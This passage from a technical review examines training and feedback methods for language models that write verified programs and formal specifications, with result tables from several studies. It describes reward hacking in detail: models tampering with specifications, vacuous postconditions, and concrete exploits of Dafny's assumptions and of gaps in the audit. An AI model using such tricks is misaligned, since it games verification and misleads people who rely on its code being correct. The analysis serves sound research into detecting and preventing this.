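Training also improved the model's use of error messages. Among code generation episodes whose first submission failed, the share that ended in a verified program rose from 38% early in training to 54% late. In Tan's multi-turn run, by contrast, extra attempts added almost nothing.

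However, a graded reward can rise without producing more verified programs. Ma and colleagues first tried a training method in which a second network predicts the reward. The reward rose on the training tasks, but the share of held-out tasks verified fell. According to the paper, the network had learned to predict the large penalties, which are easy to spot, but largely failed to account for the obligation ratio.

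### No comparison without the audit

None of the training comparisons removes the audit. The pass-or-fail run also required an intact specification and a proof without assumed steps, so the 22-point gap measures the benefit of grading but not of auditing.

The closest evidence is how often submissions failed the audit. On DafnyBench, the failure rate began between 10% and 45%, depending on the model and task, and fell to near zero for the largest model. This shows that models alter specifications even when instructed not to, and that they largely stop when doing so lowers their reward. It doesn't show how common altered specifications would have become if they had earned the full reward. LongCat-Flash-Prover's training run suggests that they could have spread quickly, because that model learned to tamper with its files within about 80 steps. Training on the same tasks without the audit, then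 auditing the submissions afterwards, would measure the effect directly.

### From a proof to a repository patch

The results so far count programs that meet a given specification. SWE-Proof allows a further check because its tasks come from real issues in Python projects. Each issue has a formal model of the required behaviour, written for the Python verifier Nagini. In the last experiment, the agent had to write both a verified Nagini program and a patch for the repository.

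After training, the agent resolved 72.5% of 109 held-out issues, up from 59.6%, an increase of 14 issues. An issue counts as resolved if the patch passes the project's own tests, which the agent never sees. Each measurement has a standard error of about four percentage points, but the rate rose fairly steadily over eight measurements. Without the proof specialist, the rate went from 62.4% to a peak of 68.8% and fell back to 63.3%, with no clear trend.

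This is better evidence of useful code than a pass rate, but it doesn't show that proofs alone improved the patches. During training, the reward for a patch was the share of failing tests it fixed, minus the share of passing tests it broke, plus a bonus of 3 for a complete fix. Both runs rewarded the patch and the proof together. A run that rewarded only the patch would show whether the proof contributed anything.

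A proof also doesn't guarantee a correct patch, since the verifier checks only the Nagini program. In the final measurement with the specialist, 95 programs verified and 79 patches passed, so at least 16 issues had a verified model of the right behaviour but a patch that failed.

### Rewarding strength against a reference

Ma and colleagues need someone to have written the specification. Yan and colleagues study the reverse task, in which a model receives Dafny code and writes the specification for it. They first trained models with a reward for valid syntax and another for passing Dafny. The models learned to leave out clauses that were hard to verify and to write postconditions like these:

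```
ensures -1.111 == -1.111
ensures 500 <= 5000
```

To stop this, the researchers added a third reward, which compares the model's specification with a reference. Let P and Q be the reference precondition and postcondition, and P̂ and Q̂ the model's. Dafny has to prove, for every input i and result o, that

P(i) ⇒ P̂(i)

P(i) and Q̂(i, o) ⇒ Q(i, o)

The first condition means that the model's precondition allows every input the reference allows. The second means that, on those inputs, the model's postcondition rejects every result the reference rejects. The model-written specification for `changeCase` would fail both conditions against an exact reference, because its precondition excludes "+" and its postcondition lets "b" become "Q".

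Each condition requires implication in only one direction, so a specification stronger than the reference can earn the reward. CLEVER's equivalence test rejected Claude's order-preserving specification for the positive numbers in a list, but that specification would earn this reward if the code preserves the order.

The training data came from about 20,000 Dafny programs, most translated from Python. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference specifications, and Dafny verified them. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on 3,000 programs, then trained them with reinforcement learning on another 4,500. The table gives results for the smallest and largest models on 512 held-out programs, with one attempt per program.

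| | 0.5B: verified | 0.5B: at least as strong as the reference | 14B: verified | 14B: at least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 33.6% | 18.0% | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Reward for passing Dafny | 92.8% | 20.7% | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| With the comparison reward added | 65.8% | 30.1% | 85.9% | 55.3% |

Rewarding acceptance alone raised the large model's pass rate by 30 points but raised the share of specifications as strong as the reference by only three. Adding the comparison with the reference to the reward lowered the pass rate by seven points and raised the share of strong specifications by 18. The same trade-off appears at all five model sizes. Because both rewards were applied to the same fine-tuned model, this is a clear example of how choosing by pass rate can favor the model that writes fewer strong specifications.

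Trained for acceptance, the smallest model passed Dafny as often as a model 28 times its size, but fewer than a quarter of its verified specifications were as strong as the reference.

The gains carried over only modestly to harder programs. On 300 programs that chain several functions together, the 14B model's pass rate rose from 8.3% after fine-tuning to 14.0% after reinforcement learning. The share at least as strong as the reference rose from 4.7% to 7.7%, a gain of nine programs.

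Yan and colleagues also looked for postconditions that went beyond anything the fine-tuned model had found in 128 attempts at the same program. The 3B model trained on all three rewards, also given 128 attempts, found such a postcondition for about 8% of programs. A version trained without the reward for passing Dafny found one for more than 17%, though its pass rate was somewhat lower. Rewarding acceptance may make a model less likely to try ambitious clauses, even when a second reward favours them.

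### Coding agents that see the Spec-Harness scores

Prompt search guided by OpenJML had not beaten the best handwritten prompt, so Misu and colleagues test whether a more informative signal would do better. They give existing coding agents, without training them, a command that returns the four Spec-Harness scores, which show whether the precondition and the postcondition are each too strong or too weak.

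Three agents each wrote specifications for 240 Java methods, once with only OpenJML and once with the scores as well. Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Codex and VeriAct, an agent built for this purpose, ran GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent had ten tool calls per method in both conditions. When agents had the scores, they were instructed to submit once both postcondition scores reached 0.75.

The researchers judged the final specifications on held-out examples that were not used for the feedback. In the table, "adequate" again means that OpenJML accepts the specification and that both of its postcondition scores are at least 0.75.

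| | Pass rate, OpenJML only | Pass rate, with scores | Adequate, OpenJML only | Adequate, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, SpecGenBench | 86% | 74% | 52% | 62% |
| Codex, SpecGenBench | 88% | 88% | 60% | 75% |
| VeriAct, SpecGenBench | 90% | 88% | 57% | 63% |
| Claude Code, FormalBench | 68% | 45% | 23% | 28% |
| Codex, FormalBench | 74% | 69% | 25% | 41% |
| VeriAct, FormalBench | 87% | 68% | 25% | 28% |

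The share of adequate specifications rose in all six comparisons, by 3 to 16 percentage points. The increase was statistically significant for Codex on both benchmarks and for Claude Code on SpecGenBench. In each of those three comparisons, 14 to 22 failures became successes when the scores were used, and at most three successes became failures. The other three gains could be due to chance, particularly because each agent ran only once per method.

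Codex also wrote better preconditions, although it was not instructed to optimise them. On SpecGenBench, the share of tasks where the precondition admitted at least three-quarters of the valid inputs rose from 72% to 84%.

The size of the benefit is uncertain for two reasons. First, an agent given the scores took 1.4 to 2.2 times as long per task and had a reason to continue after OpenJML first accepted its work. An agent told to keep strengthening its specification, but given no scores, might also have improved. Second, the final evaluation uses the same kind of score as the feedback. Its examples are new, so the agent can't have memorised them, but the specifications could still suit Spec-Harness better than they suit a person. A blind human rating of the specifications would help check this, because the scores agree only partly with human judgement.

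### Why a better specification can lower the pass rate

Claude Code's pass rate on FormalBench fell by 23 points with the scores, but its specifications improved. In round numbers, 82 of 120 specifications passed without the scores, and 28 of those were adequate. With the scores, 54 passed and 34 of those were adequate, so inadequate passes fell from 54 to 20.

A stronger postcondition gives the verifier more to prove. For the largest-element task, the postcondition `true` needs no invariants. Requiring `m` to be at least as large as every element takes one invariant, and requiring `m` to occur in the list takes another. The proof can fail on either invariant, even though the program hasn't changed and the postcondition is true of it.

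Spec-Harness doesn't help agents find loop invariants. It checks a postcondition on a stub without loops, so an agent can reach the target without finding any. OpenJML then has to verify the real method, including its loops. On 37 tasks, Claude Code submitted a specification that met the target but did not verify. The agents also used one or two of their ten calls to get the scores, which left fewer for repairing proofs.

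The fall therefore depends on the budget and on how well the model writes proofs. Codex gained 15 points on SpecGenBench with no loss in its pass rate. With more calls, Claude Code might well prove some of its 37 unproved specifications, but Misu and colleagues did not vary the budget.

### What each design needs

| Design | What the model writes | What must already be right |
|---|---|---|
| Graded reward with an audit | The program, its proof, or both | The specification, plus a reference proof for the probes |
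| Comparison with a reference | The specification | A reference specification for every program |
| Spec-Harness feedback | The specification | A working program, from which to generate examples |

A trusted specification takes the most work of these to produce, but it is also the strongest check on correctness. It can describe software that doesn't exist yet, while the other two designs start from code. Claude wrote the reference specifications in *Re:Form* from code, so they may describe a bug as intended behavior. Examples take the least work, because running the program produces them, but they too treat whatever the program does as correct.

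The designs could also work in sequence. Feedback from examples could help a model draft a specification, a person could correct it, and the graded reward could then train models to meet it. None of the three experiments tested this.

### How the new scores could be gamed

The graded reward doesn't check whether the frozen specification is adequate. In the cowbell task, a program that returned 0 would verify, pass the audit and earn the full 3 points, just as it earned the full reward in Tan's run.

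Partial credit can itself reward a wrong program over a correct one, as another logged episode shows. The task was to find the first two numbers in an unsorted array that add up to a target. The model's first program searched inwards from both ends, which works only on sorted arrays. It also stated the postconditions as loop invariants. Dafny could not prove the invariants, but it assumes them when it checks the rest of the program, so it accepted the postconditions. The specification contains no loops, so the failed invariants did not lower the program's ratio, which was 1.0. A later program used a correct search but lacked the invariants, and its ratio was 0.67 until the specialist completed the proof.

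In principle, a model could exploit this by putting a single false assertion at the end of a program, since Dafny reports the failure and then assumes the assertion is true. The trick earns at most 1 point, while a complete proof earns at least 2. It matters most on tasks where no attempt verifies, which are the ones partial credit is meant to help with.

The audit may also have a gap. Ma and colleagues describe a specification check that compares signatures, contracts and type declarations, but they don't mention the bodies of helper functions. According to one appendix, code generation removes these bodies along with the others, so the model has to write them. As with AxDafny's script, a model could then make a postcondition trivial by redefining one of its terms. Unless the audit also checks the definitions, some of the 93.5% could be such passes. The researchers also acknowledge that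 the proof check catches only the constructs on its forbidden list.

In *Re:Form*, a model gets the full reward for matching the reference, however weak the reference is. The comparison also depends on ordinary verification, because the postcondition `false` implies every other postcondition and so would pass the comparison. Only the requirement to prove that the code satisfies the postcondition rules it out.

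One published example raises doubts about the comparison. The task is to find the letter "p" in a square grid. The reference specification assumes that the grid contains one and requires the result to be its position. The model's postcondition constrains results in which both coordinates are −1 or neither is, but not results such as (−1, 5). Yan and colleagues call the model's specification strictly stronger than the reference, even though the reference rejects (−1, 5). The example may be misprinted, or the comparison may have been too lenient because they run it inside the program, where Dafny can also use facts about the code.

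With Spec-Harness, an agent could reach the target of 0.75 by writing a precondition that excludes up to a quarter of the tested inputs, or by listing a method's few possible results without specifying which inputs produce each one. Misu and colleagues do not report either trick in the agents' work, but these agents received the scores only as advice. A model trained on the scores for thousands of steps would have far more opportunity to find such tricks.
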